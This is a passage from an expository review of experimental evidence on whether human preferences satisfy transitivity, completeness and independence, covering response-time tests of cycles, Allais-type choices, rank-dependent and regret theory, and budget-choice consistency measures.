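The same averaging rules out changing rankings as an explanation of a revealed cycle. If utility numbers describe a person's preferences at each moment, then u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) always add up to zero, even if the numbers change. Their averages also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, but a cycle requires them to be. The adviser who ranked three meeting places differently on different days would therefore fail the condition for at least one pair, unless she was exactly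 indifferent on average.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing sets of data. In the first, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries. The second came from the 30 people whose brains Kalenscher and his colleagues had scanned. One of those 30 chose as follows:

| Choice | How often |
|---|---|
| $400 with a 41% chance, over $425 with a 38% chance | 65% |
| $425 with a 38% chance, over $450 with a 35% chance | 90% |
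| $450 with a 35% chance, over $400 with a 41% chance | 60% |

All three preferences met the condition, so this person had a revealed cycle. Another participant had similar percentages with different lotteries, but one of the three preferences did not meet it at some deadline, so that case is undecided.

The researchers examined every loop of three or more lotteries in each experiment. In the first data set, an average of 21 percent of the loops had a revealed preference at every step, and 19 percent of those were circular. In the second, the figures were 54 and 14 percent. Revealed cycles made up about 4 percent of all loops in the first data set and 7 percent in the second. These are lower limits, since some loops without a revealed preference at every step may also be circular. All 60 people in the first data set had at least one revealed cycle, but some of the 30 in the second had none.

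The most frequent cycles were like the one in the table. Several times in a row, people accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, and then they gave up a much better chance for a much larger prize. Tversky's students showed the reverse cycle.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. Many experiments support the assumption that stronger preferences produce faster choices, but other factors, such as a prize that is easier to read, could also make people choose one option faster. The theorem concerns exact choice rates and response times, whereas the second data set has only about 20 choices per pair. The person in the table chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one about 12 times out of 20. Random choice would favor the $450 lottery at least that strongly about a quarter of the time, although it would less often put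 the same lottery ahead at every deadline. The results still make it harder to attribute all cycles to hesitation between nearly equal options, because about 90 percent of violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the second data set involved only pairs on which the person was faster than usual.

### Comparing options whole or one quality at a time

A brochure with one page per city might encourage the friend to give Havana, Paris and Venice overall scores and so rank them. A table with one row for prices and another for food would encourage her to keep comparing the cities one quality at a time.

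*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* reports three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication of another. Participants violated transitivity less often when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole. All the information for a choice appeared on one screen. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes* (2023), which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, explains that the choices were identical and that the screen grouped the information either by attribute or by option. The later version also describes two rules of thumb for comparing options and finds that they explain the violations that did occur.

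The effect of grouping gives whoever designs the screen some power to prevent cycles.

How people think about the options can affect whether their choices are transitive, even when the display stays the same. In four experiments on consumer products, *Holistic versus analytical processing preference transitivity* found more transitive choices when people thought about three individuals who would like each product than when they thought about three of its features. The same was true when people considered why they would buy a product instead of how they would use it, or chose for the distant future instead of the near future. In the fourth experiment, people first did an unrelated task that directed their attention to either the whole of a picture or its details, and those who had attended to the whole then made more transitive choices. Any one of these differences could have another cause,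 but together they suggest that people are less likely to have circular preferences when they judge each option as a whole.

### How common are cycles?

The share of people who ever produce a cycle is a poor measure of circular preferences, because it grows with the number of opportunities. All 100 of Butler and Pogrebna's students produced at least one cycle in the ten sets they faced twice, but almost anyone choosing by coin toss would too. A better measure is how often the same person repeats the same cycle. By that measure, a minority of people have circular preferences between lotteries designed to produce them, and only a few have them most of the time.

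Cycles are probably less common among the choices people ordinarily face than in these experiments or Tversky's. Even Butler and Pogrebna's control set produced very few. An observer who knows nothing special about the options will usually do well to assume that preferences between them are transitive. He has more reason for doubt if the options differ in several qualities, small differences could add up to a large one, and the person choosing compares one quality at a time.

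Practice can make cycles less common. In the experiment in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people chose repeatedly from the same lotteries and were not forced to pick one. The share who violated transitivity in at least one of five sets of three lotteries fell from 25 percent at the start to 12 percent by the end. The researchers suggest that people were discovering or forming their preferences as they went along. But Birnbaum's student acquired a cycle after 21 sessions, so experience can also have the opposite effect.

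Cycles were also uncommon in a study that seems not to have been designed to produce them. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) asked 76 people to choose between pairs of ways to divide a budget. Sixty-nine (91 percent) made transitive choices throughout. But each person saw three versions of the options, and only 26 (34 percent) ranked them in the same order in all three. Predictions of a person's choices in one version based on her answers in another would therefore have failed much more often because her order changed than because her choices were circular.

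## Allais-type choices test independence, not transitivity or completeness

The best-known evidence against expected utility comes from two choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. People's answers can violate independence, but they can't violate transitivity, because the two choices have no option in common and any pair of answers therefore fits some ranking of the four options. The answers can't reveal incomplete preferences either, because people have to pick an option each time.

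### Allais's two choices

Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. In dollars, Allais's options are:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice, safe** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **First choice, risky** | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| **Second choice, safe** | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| **Second choice, risky** | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

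Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. They don't want to gamble with a guaranteed $1 million, but when they will probably win nothing either way, a 10 percent chance seems much like an 11 percent chance, and $5 million is far more than $1 million.

No one who maximizes expected utility would answer this way. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes.

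1. She takes the safe option first, so u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).
2. Subtract 0.89u(1) from both sides: 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).
3. She takes the risky option second, so 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).
4. Subtract 0.89u(0) from both sides: 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. The table shows why these choices test independence. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she takes, so under independence they should not affect her decision. The two choices are identical on the other 11 tickets.

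### Dividing both chances by the same number

Allais gave a second example in the same paper. Someone chooses between 100 million francs for certain and a 98 percent chance of 500 million, and then between the same prizes with both chances divided by 100. The best-known version is one that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979:

- First choice: 3,000 for sure, or an 80 percent chance of 4,000.
- Second choice: a 25 percent chance of 3,000, or a 20 percent chance of 4,000.

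The chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first. We can set the utility of winning nothing to 0 without changing any preference. Someone who takes the safe option in the first choice has u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). If she takes the riskier option in the second, then 0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000). Multiplying by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

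*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) recounts that 80 percent of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects took the safe option in the first choice and 65 percent took the risky one in the second. If the same people made both choices, at least 45 percent of them chose the safe option first and the risky one second. Nobody can check the exact share because the raw data are lost. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect, and they call the pattern in Allais's first example the common-consequence effect or the Allais paradox.

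### A ranking that gives the usual answers

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in the early 1980s, can produce both patterns. It replaces probabilities with weights, calculated using a function g that turns probabilities into numbers between 0 and 1, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. A prize's weight is g(the chance of getting that prize or better) minus g(the chance of getting something better). A lottery's value is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the prize's weight. If g(p) = p, this is expected utility.

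Take someone with g(p) = p/(2 − p) who values small sums at face value. An 80 percent chance gets a weight of 0.8/1.2 = 0.667. For the common-ratio choices:

| Option | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 1 | **3,000** |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.667 | 2,667 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.143 | 429 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.111 | **444** |

She makes the usual choices. Lowering the chance of a prize from 100 to 80 percent reduces the weight she gives it by a third, while lowering the chance from 25 to 20 percent reduces the weight by only 22 percent. Under expected utility, both reductions would be 20 percent.

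She can give the usual answers to Allais's first example too. Suppose her first million matters far more to her than the next four, so that $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2. The safe option in the first choice is worth 1. The risky option gives her at least $1 million with 99 percent probability, which has a weight of 0.980, and $5 million with 10 percent probability, which has a weight of 0.053. It is therefore worth

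0.053 × 1.2 + (0.980 − 0.053) × 1 = 0.991,

so she takes the safe option. In the second choice, the 11 percent chance of $1 million is worth 0.058 and the 10 percent chance of $5 million is worth 0.063, so she takes the risky one.

This rule gives every lottery a number, so its ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive. An observer who knew her weights and utilities could predict her choice from any list of lotteries. The usual Allais answers are therefore not evidence against completeness or transitivity.

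Her violation of independence may also be small. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2026) uses a weighting function that other researchers estimated from experiments. A person with these weights also makes the usual common-ratio choices, but her second choice changes if the 25 percent chance of 3,000 becomes 27 percent. The estimated weights never differ from the probabilities by more than about 0.1. An observer who assumed that such a person maximized expected utility would mispredict her choices mainly when two options were nearly equal in value.

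### The same answers without a ranking

The usual answers do not show that a person has a ranking, either, because regret theory, which does not assume transitivity, can also produce the common-ratio effect. The person in the earlier example squares each difference in payoff and weights it by its probability, which led to a cycle among the long shot, the likely bet and the sure thing. The table applies her rule to the common-ratio choices, with prizes in thousands.

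| Choice | In favour of the safe option | In favour of the risky option | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 × 0.20 = 1.80 | 1 × 0.80 = 0.80 | Safe |
| Second, separate draws | 9 × 0.20 = 1.80 | 16 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.05 = 2.45 | Risky |
| Second, same tickets | 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 | 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 | Safe |

In the second row, a separate draw decides each lottery. The safe lottery wins alone 20 percent of the time, the risky one wins alone 15 percent of the time, and both win 5 percent of the time. In the third row, one draw from 100 tickets decides both. The safe lottery wins on tickets 1 to 25 and the risky one on tickets 1 to 20. She no longer switches, but the person with rank-dependent utility switches in either case. The usual answers alone don't distinguish these two people, but an experimenter could tell them apart by changing how the two lotteries' winning tickets overlap.

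Incomplete preferences could also explain these choices. Suppose someone cannot rank a sure 3,000 against an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Independence in its usual form holds in both directions, so she cannot rank the two lotteries in the second choice either. If she has to choose, she might take a sure gain whenever there is one and otherwise take the larger prize. She would then give the usual answers even though her preferences satisfy independence and transitivity. An experimenter could check for this with the small-improvement test, which adds a few dollars to whichever option she turned down.

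So the answers refute independence only if they express preferences, and even then they don't show whether transitivity also fails. Finding that out requires testing transitivity on the same people, as some of the budget experiments in the next section do.

### Games between players who violate independence

A player who maximises expected utility and is indifferent between two strategies is willing to randomise between them with any probabilities. Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium relies on this willingness, which players who violate independence may lack.

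Suppose the photographer values a front-door picture at 1 and a back-door picture at 2, and uses the weighting function g(p) = p/(2 − p). If the celebrity leaves by the front with probability q, the front door is worth g(q) to him and the back door 2g(1 − q). Both are worth 0.457 when q is about 0.63. Under expected utility, the two doors are equally good when q is 2/3.

If he tosses a coin to choose a door, he has a 31.4 percent chance of the front-door picture and an 18.6 percent chance of the back-door one. This gamble is worth g(0.186) + g(0.5) = 0.103 + 0.333 = 0.436, so he would rather go to either door than toss the coin. Because his weighting function curves upwards, a mixture of two equally good options is never better than the options themselves, and here it is worse. He therefore never randomises, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

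Crawford's remedy in *Equilibrium without Independence* is an equilibrium in the players' beliefs. Nash's definition requires a player to be as uncertain about his own choice as his opponent is, and Crawford dropped this requirement. In an equilibrium in beliefs, every choice a player thinks the other might make is a best choice given the other's beliefs. For example, the photographer believes the celebrity will leave by the front with probability 0.63, and she believes he is equally likely to be at either door. Both doors are then best choices for both players. He picks one, and she doesn't know which.

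Crawford proved that an equilibrium in beliefs always exists in finite games if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. When players are willing to randomise, it coincides with Nash equilibrium. Players randomise only if they prefer to, so the objection that businesspeople don't toss coins does not apply. An earlier result describes what players must know for their beliefs to form such an equilibrium. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends that result to a large class of preferences that violate expected utility.

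Other players may strictly prefer to randomise. Crawford compares them to shoppers who like variety. If such a player is offered a new lottery in exchange for her own and can choose the probability of swapping, she raises that probability gradually from zero to one as the new lottery improves. Someone who dislikes mixtures switches from zero to one all at once, and would even pay to avoid a coin toss between the two lotteries. Nash's proof still holds when players like mixtures, but a player must be able to commit to the result of her draw, because otherwise she may want to draw again.

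Evidence from before 1990 did not clearly show whether people tend to like or dislike mixtures of lotteries. Crawford reports an experiment by Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang in which people ranked two lotteries and a mixture of them. In 45 percent of cases, the ranking was inconsistent with expected utility. Of these rankings, 59 percent were consistent with liking mixtures and 41 percent with disliking them. Three later experiments found that violations were split about evenly between the two.

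### How often the effect appears

In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reanalysed 143 versions of the common-ratio experiment from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices. They compared how many people switched from the safe option to the risky one with how many switched the other way. The table also gives the results of their similar study of Allais's first example.

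| Result | Common-ratio experiments | Allais-paradox experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Usual effect | 85 (59%) | 38 (47%) |
| No effect | 43 (30%) | 27 (33%) |
| Reverse effect | 15 (10%) | 16 (20%) |
| **Total** | **143** | **81** |

Many of the original researchers were studying something else, such as smoking or decisions by couples, so they had little reason to publish only experiments in which the effect appeared.

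How often the common-ratio pattern appears depends heavily on the experiment's design. It appears more often when the experimenter divides the chances by a larger number. Going from Kahneman and Tversky's ratio of one quarter to Allais's one hundredth raises its predicted frequency by about 13 percentage points. The pattern is also more common when the two prizes are close together. Describing the lotteries by simple probabilities, instead of as frequencies or in several stages, makes it more common by about 21 percentage points.

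The effect of prize size is less clear. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the usual pattern more often when imaginary prizes were larger and less often when real prizes were larger. The estimate for real prizes was not statistically significant once they allowed for similarities between studies from the same country. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, instead found that deviations from expected utility in Allais's choices increased with the stakes.

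### How noise can imitate the effect

Someone who maximizes expected utility but makes mistakes can also show the common-ratio effect. Suppose the utility of 3,000 is 10 and that of 4,000 is 11. In the first choice, the expected utility is 10 for the safe option and 8.8 for the risky one, a difference of 1.2. In the second choice, the chances are divided by four, so the expected utilities are 2.5 and 2.2, a difference of only 0.3. The smaller difference makes a mistake more likely.

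Suppose each time she compares two options, she misjudges the difference by a random amount between −2 and 2, with every amount equally likely. She then takes the safe option 80 percent of the time in the first choice and 57.5 percent in the second. If her mistakes are independent, she switches from safe to risky 34 percent of the time and from risky to safe 11.5 percent of the time. Switching from safe to risky, the usual Allais pattern, is about three times as common as the reverse, although her underlying preferences satisfy independence.

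Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute this picture of an expected utility maximizer. They point out that if the noise affects the value of each lottery separately, the preferences she acts on at any moment almost never satisfy independence. If the noise instead affects the utility of each prize, she follows expected utility every time she chooses, and dividing the chances doesn't change how often she takes the safe option. A difference between 80 and 57.5 percent would then be evidence against the theory. The dispute is partly about which kind of noise people have, which can't be determined from two choices.

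### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid mistaking noise for a common-ratio preference by asking people to value lotteries. For example, a person states what sure amount is as good to her as an 80 percent chance of $100. She also states what amount, received with a 25 percent chance, is as good as a 20 percent chance of $100. Under expected utility the two amounts are equal. If she has a common-ratio preference, the second is larger, because she needs a bigger prize to give up the riskier lottery when the chances of winning are low. Noise makes both answers less precise, but if the errors average zero dollars, they create no difference between the average answers.

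An online experiment with 900 participants found no systematic common-ratio preference. The same participants also chose between lotteries, and their choices showed how noise can produce the common-ratio effect in people who have no such preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise may not average out in dollars. Suppose a person's utility for money is its square root, so that $100 has a utility of 10. In the example above, both amounts should be $64. If her judgement of each lottery is off by 1 in either direction, her first answer is $49 or $81, which average $65. Her second answer is $16 or $144, because when the chance of winning is one quarter, a mistake of 1 changes the utility of her answer by 4. These average $80, so she appears to have a common-ratio preference when she does not.

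In this example, the bias creates an effect, so it cannot explain why the valuations showed none. The bias could hide an effect if people were much less precise in the first task than in the second. Counting how often the second answer is larger avoids the bias from the curve, but the count can be misleading if the mistakes in the two tasks are related in certain ways.

### Whether the majority switches

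Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to keep asking for choices but apply a stricter test. They treat an option as preferred if people choose it more than half the time, and count a common-ratio effect only if the majority choice switches from the safe option to the risky one. The noisy person above counts as an expected utility maximizer under this test, because she takes the safe option more than half the time in both choices.

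| | Usual effect | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|
| 143 earlier experiments, any fall in safe choices | 79% | – |
| 143 earlier experiments, majority switches | 41% | 7% |
| 2024 data, majority switches | 10% | 10% |

The stricter test is reliable for one person under many kinds of noise, but it can be wrong about a group. Suppose 80 people out of 100 prefer the safe options. They make no mistakes in the first choice, but find the second so close that they toss a coin. The other 20 always take the risky options. Then 80 percent take the safe option in the first choice, and 60 percent take the risky one in the second. The majority switches although nobody's preferences violate independence. Kahneman and Tversky's figures of 80 and 65 percent are only slightly more extreme. The 41 percent is therefore the share of experiments in which the majority switched, and noise could explain some of those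 switches.

A test that accepts every pattern of this sort as consistent with expected utility would almost never detect a violation. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments in which people have the common-ratio preference but make random mistakes. This permissive test rejected expected utility in three of the experiments, and the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

They also offer an explanation for the low figure in the 2024 data. A person with a common-ratio preference switches only if the safe and risky options are close in value. They tested a typical model of such a person on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The modelled person switched in 383 of them (10.5 percent), always when the sure amount was within 20 percent of the risky option's average winnings. This may explain why the usual effect was rare, but not why the reverse effect appeared just as often,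 since the model never produces the reverse effect when it predicts the usual one.

### Repeated choices and response times

Having each person make the same choice many times avoids the problem of mixing different people together. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times. They applied the response-time method from the previous section, which counts a preference as revealed only if, for every deadline, the same option was chosen more often among the choices made by then. About 90 percent of the preferences met this condition.

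The table shows how many students preferred the risky option in the choice with a sure option and in the choice without one. It includes only students who revealed a preference in both choices.

| Set of lotteries | With a sure option | Without a sure option |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio 1 | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio 2 | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio 3 | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence 1 | 37% | 52% |
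| Common consequence 2 | 33% | 31% |
| Common consequence 3 | 34% | 53% |

In the first common-ratio set, at least 52 percent of these students must have switched from safe to risky, since 61 percent preferred the risky option in one choice and only 9 percent in the other. Some classifications based on 11 repetitions will be wrong, but mistakes would have to be common and one-sided to produce differences this large. This is the best evidence that the common-ratio effect reflects real preferences in many people, at least for lotteries like these (in one set, a sure 16 Swiss francs against an 80 percent chance of 21). The evidence for Allais's first pattern is weaker, and one of its three sets shows no effect.

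### Away from the usual probabilities

About a third of the common-ratio experiments used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, and 42 percent of the experiments on the Allais paradox used Allais's own. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues compared these experiments with the rest in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026). They measured the effect as the share of people taking the safe option in the first choice minus the share taking it in the second.

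| | Usual probabilities | Other probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Common-ratio effect | 30 points | 19 points |
| Allais paradox | 17 points | −3 points |

They then asked 2,102 people online for valuations at 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both effects near the combinations usually tested. Across much of the remaining range, they found a modest common-ratio effect, but Allais's first pattern was clearly reversed. The common-ratio effect faded as the second choice became more like the first, and disappeared at the two largest ratios. The most frequent individual pattern accounted for only 15 percent of observations, so a particular person's choices would still be hard to predict from the averages.

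Rank-dependent utility in its usual form does not fit this combination of results, and neither do the other leading alternatives to expected utility that the researchers considered. Participants also tended to like mixtures of a sure amount and a lottery. If people feel the same about mixing strategies, players who refuse to randomise, like the photographer, may be less common than Crawford feared. But the photographer's two doors are both gambles, and the experiment tested only mixtures with a sure amount.

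## Testing all the axioms together with budget choices

Allais's choice problems test independence, and experiments like Tversky's test transitivity. To test both axioms on the same person, economists ask her to divide a budget among goods at many different sets of prices, then look for contradictions among her choices. Each choice is informative because she passes up every other basket she could have afforded.

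### Contradictions between baskets

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on bread and cheese.

| | Bread | Cheese | She buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Week 1** | $1 | $2 | 2 bread, 4 cheese | $8 |
| **Week 2** | $2 | $1 | 4 bread, 2 cheese | $8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and had $2 left for more food, so she seems to prefer the week 1 basket. In week 2 she seems to prefer the week 2 basket. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). Under WARP, if she chooses x when she could have afforded y, then x must cost at least as much as y whenever she chooses y.

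With three goods, her choices can form a cycle even if no two of them contradict each other. Suppose she now spends $8 a week on bread, cheese and fruit. Basket 1 contains two units each of bread and fruit, basket 2 contains two each of bread and cheese, and basket 3 contains two each of cheese and fruit.

| | Bread, cheese, fruit | She buys | Basket 1 costs | Basket 2 costs | Basket 3 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
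| **Week 1** | $1, $2, $3 | Basket 1 | $8 | $6 | $10 |
| **Week 2** | $3, $1, $2 | Basket 2 | $10 | $8 | $6 |
| **Week 3** | $2, $3, $1 | Basket 3 | $6 | $10 | $8 |

She chooses basket 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. But she never reverses a choice between two baskets, because when she buys the one she rejected earlier, she can't afford the one she chose over it. These choices satisfy WARP but violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids contradictions along a chain of any length.

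A purely circular contradiction, in which no two choices contradict each other directly, cannot occur with two goods, as the economist Hugh Rose proved in 1958. A graph with bread on the horizontal axis shows why for three baskets, labeled L, M and R from least bread to most. Suppose a shopper chooses L over M, M over R, and R over L, each time passing up something cheaper. If she could have afforded M when she chose R, then her choices of M and R contradict each other. If she couldn't, M lies above R's budget line, while L and R do not, so M is above the straight line from L to R. L's budget line starts at L and passes above M, so it must also pass above R. She could therefore have afforded R when she chose L, and those two choices contradict each other. A cycle in the other direction is the mirror image. An experiment with only two goods therefore can't find a purely circular contradiction,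 even if people's preferences are circular.

Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem establishes that a finite set of budget choices fits some continuous utility function that increases with the amount of each good if and only if the choices satisfy GARP. An observer can therefore test whether a person's choices fit a complete and transitive ranking without guessing what she likes. If they do, she may still have chosen without consulting such a ranking.

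### Measuring the size of a contradiction

People who make dozens of choices almost always contradict themselves, so economists also measure how serious the contradictions are. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest share of each budget that we can use to work out which baskets a person turned down before contradictions appear. For the bread and cheese, the index is 0.8, because if we count only baskets that cost less than $8 as ones she turned down, neither week's basket counts as turned down in the other week. For the three-week cycle, it is 0.75. If the week 1 basket had cost $9.90 in week 2, the index would have been 0.99, because the contradiction disappears once either basket no longer counts as turned down.

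In 2011 the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a money-pump index, which measures how much an exploiter could earn. In week 1 he buys the week 2 basket for $8, and in week 2 he buys the week 1 basket for $8. If he could sell her each basket at the prices of the week she chose it, he would receive $20 and make $4. The index is his profit as a share of her spending, here 20 percent. In symbols, if she buys x at prices p and y at prices q, it is

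[(p·x − p·y) + (q·y − q·x)] / (p·x + q·y),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. For a longer cycle, the numerator adds up the savings she passes up at each step. The three-week shopper passes up $2 each week, so she could lose $6 out of $24, or 25 percent.

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to supermarket purchases, combined into monthly totals. The contradictions were also small by Afriat's measure. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average efficiency of 0.976 for these data, so ignoring savings of about 2 percent would remove a typical household's contradictions. The two indices usually agree closely. In Chen and colleagues' own supermarket data, people's rankings on the two had a correlation of 0.89.

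### Three accounts and fifty budgets

Budget choices can also test expected utility if the goods are payments that depend on chance. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, asked 168 students at two Californian universities to divide a budget among three accounts. Each account had a one in three chance of being chosen, and the student received only the tokens in the chosen account. Each student made this decision for 50 budgets with different prices, and the computer picked one of the 50 decisions at random to pay out in money.

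Because the accounts are equally likely to pay, some choices are wasteful whatever a student thinks about risk. Suppose tokens cost 1, 2 and 3 in the three accounts and the budget is 60. A student who buys 5, 20 and 5 tokens is equally likely to receive each amount. She could get the same lottery for 45 by buying 20 of the cheapest tokens and 5 of each of the others, then spend the remaining 15 on more tokens. Her choice violates stochastic dominance, which rules out choosing a lottery when another affordable one gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. This choice alone does not violate GARP, since it could maximise a utility function that puts more weight on the second account.

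Dembo and colleagues therefore calculated three efficiency scores for each student. The first measures how closely the choices fit any utility function, the second how closely they fit one that respects stochastic dominance, and the third how closely they fit expected utility.

| Choices must fit | Perfect score | Score above 0.95 | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% | 0.968 |
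| One that respects stochastic dominance | 0% | 28.0% | 0.898 |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% | 0.874 |

At the 0.95 threshold, 72 percent of students fail when the utility function must respect dominance. Another 12 percent pass that test but fail expected utility. A theory such as rank-dependent utility, which drops independence but keeps a ranking and dominance, could make a difference at this threshold only for that 12 percent. The average student's score falls 12.5 points short of perfect when dominance is required, and another 2.3 points when expected utility is required. The first shortfall is larger than the additional one for 85 percent of students. Dembo and colleagues conclude that departures from independence are small compared with departures from ordering (completeness and transitivity), dominance, or both.

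Judging by the medians, requiring a ranking accounts for a shortfall of about 3 percent of the budget, adding dominance for another 7, and adding expected utility for another 2. Most of the shortfall seems to come from dominance. Departures from ordering alone are about as small as departures from independence, so these results don't show that most students lack anything close to a complete and transitive ranking.

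The scores may also miss some violations of independence. If one careless choice lowers a student's dominance score to 0.90, violations of independence that would have lowered it only to 0.95 may not show up. To see how much this matters, Dembo and colleagues simulated students who chose at random but respected dominance to a given degree. Among those with dominance scores above 0.95, the shortfall from dominance was larger than the additional shortfall from expected utility for 66 percent of real students but only 4 percent of simulated ones. Real students were therefore closer to expected utility than the scoring method alone would explain.

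The design is also an easier test of independence than Allais's, because every account had a one in three chance and students never compared an 11 percent chance with a 10 percent one. The result is therefore compatible with the common-ratio effect that other experimenters found with different probabilities.

The test of expected utility was much more demanding with three accounts than it would have been with two. Just over 20 percent of simulated students who always respected dominance but otherwise chose at random scored above 0.9 for expected utility with three accounts, compared with more than 80 percent with two.

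### When the probabilities are unknown

In many games, players don't know how likely each outcome is. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg used thought experiments to argue that people avoid bets with unknown probabilities, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 students faced the same kind of task but knew only that the second account had a one in three chance of paying. The other two accounts shared the remaining two thirds chance in unknown proportions.

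Budget choices can reveal ambiguity aversion without violating GARP. Suppose the first account is cheapest and the second has the middle price, but a student buys more of the second than of the first. If she respects dominance and has fixed beliefs, she must think the first account is less likely to pay than the second, which has a one in three chance. If she still buys the most of the second when the first and third accounts swap prices, she must think the third also has less than a one in three chance. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the chances of the first and third accounts must add up to two thirds.

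Uncertainty did not make students noticeably less consistent. The choices of twenty students (13.0 percent) fitted some utility function perfectly, and the distributions of scores for any utility function and for expected utility were statistically indistinguishable from those in the experiment with known probabilities. But relaxing expected utility made more difference here. Only 28.6 percent of students scored above 0.9 for expected utility, while 68.2 percent did when the utility function could treat the two uncertain accounts differently from the known one. For 52 percent of students, this change removed more than half of the shortfall in their score. An observer who ignores ambiguity aversion may therefore mispredict many people who have consistent preferences.

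### Do contradictions show incomplete preferences?

In the experiment with known probabilities, 141 of the 168 students violated GARP, and every one of them also violated WARP. Only 23 students had a circular contradiction that did not contain a pairwise one. For all but four students, removing all contradictions required the same cut in budgets as removing only the pairwise ones. The students who faced unknown probabilities showed a similar pattern.

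Regret theory and Fishburn's SSB utility allow circular preferences but assume that people can compare every pair of options. Someone with such preferences could make the three-week shopper's choices, but not those of the shopper who bought bread and cheese. Dembo and colleagues therefore conclude that these theories cannot explain the contradictions. In their study of uncertainty, they treat a WARP violation as a failure of completeness. If the shopper can't rank the two baskets, she can choose one in week 1 and the other in week 2 without going against any preference.

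This inference assumes that she notices and values every saving. Someone like the coffee drinker, who has complete preferences but misses small differences, could violate WARP. Chen and colleagues mention that the efficiency index can similarly be interpreted as measuring how different two baskets must be before a person can tell them apart.

Mistakes are another explanation. Fifty choices form 1,225 pairs, and the median student contradicted herself in four of them, though this is not an error rate because many of the pairs could not have produced a contradiction. She used a mouse to pick points on a three-dimensional graph, and ignoring savings of about 3 percent would remove her contradictions. Small slips could easily cause these contradictions even if she has a complete ranking. They could also explain why purely circular contradictions are rare, since at least three choices must form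 a cycle while no two of them conflict. A person with circular preferences who makes mistakes would violate WARP too, so the students' pairwise contradictions don't prove that their preferences are never circular.

Slips are a less convincing explanation for the tenth of students with scores of 0.83 or below. Dembo and colleagues also calculated scores from random halves of each student's choices and found them very similar to the full scores. They take this as evidence against occasional lapses into near-random choice, though it doesn't rule out small errors throughout. They mention a 2024 experiment by Breig and Feldman in which people's decisions improved when they could revise them, which suggests at least some inconsistencies are mistakes.

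Finally, a person's tastes may change. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) shows that the same contradiction can come from someone with fixed tastes who wastes money or from someone with changing tastes who chooses perfectly. Large changes seem less likely within one experiment than over months of shopping, but they can occur. Chen and colleagues found that people's choices in the two halves of a risk experiment fitted different preferences, and that their choices were more consistent in the second half.

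Budget choices can't show which explanation is right, because they give people no way to report that they cannot compare two baskets. The next section covers experiments that let people report this. Errors or unnoticed differences are enough to explain the median student's small contradictions. Incomplete preferences may explain some of the larger ones, but so may rules of thumb or tastes that depend on the budget. Dembo and colleagues suggest both of these as subjects for new theories.

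### Consistency in shops and in experiments

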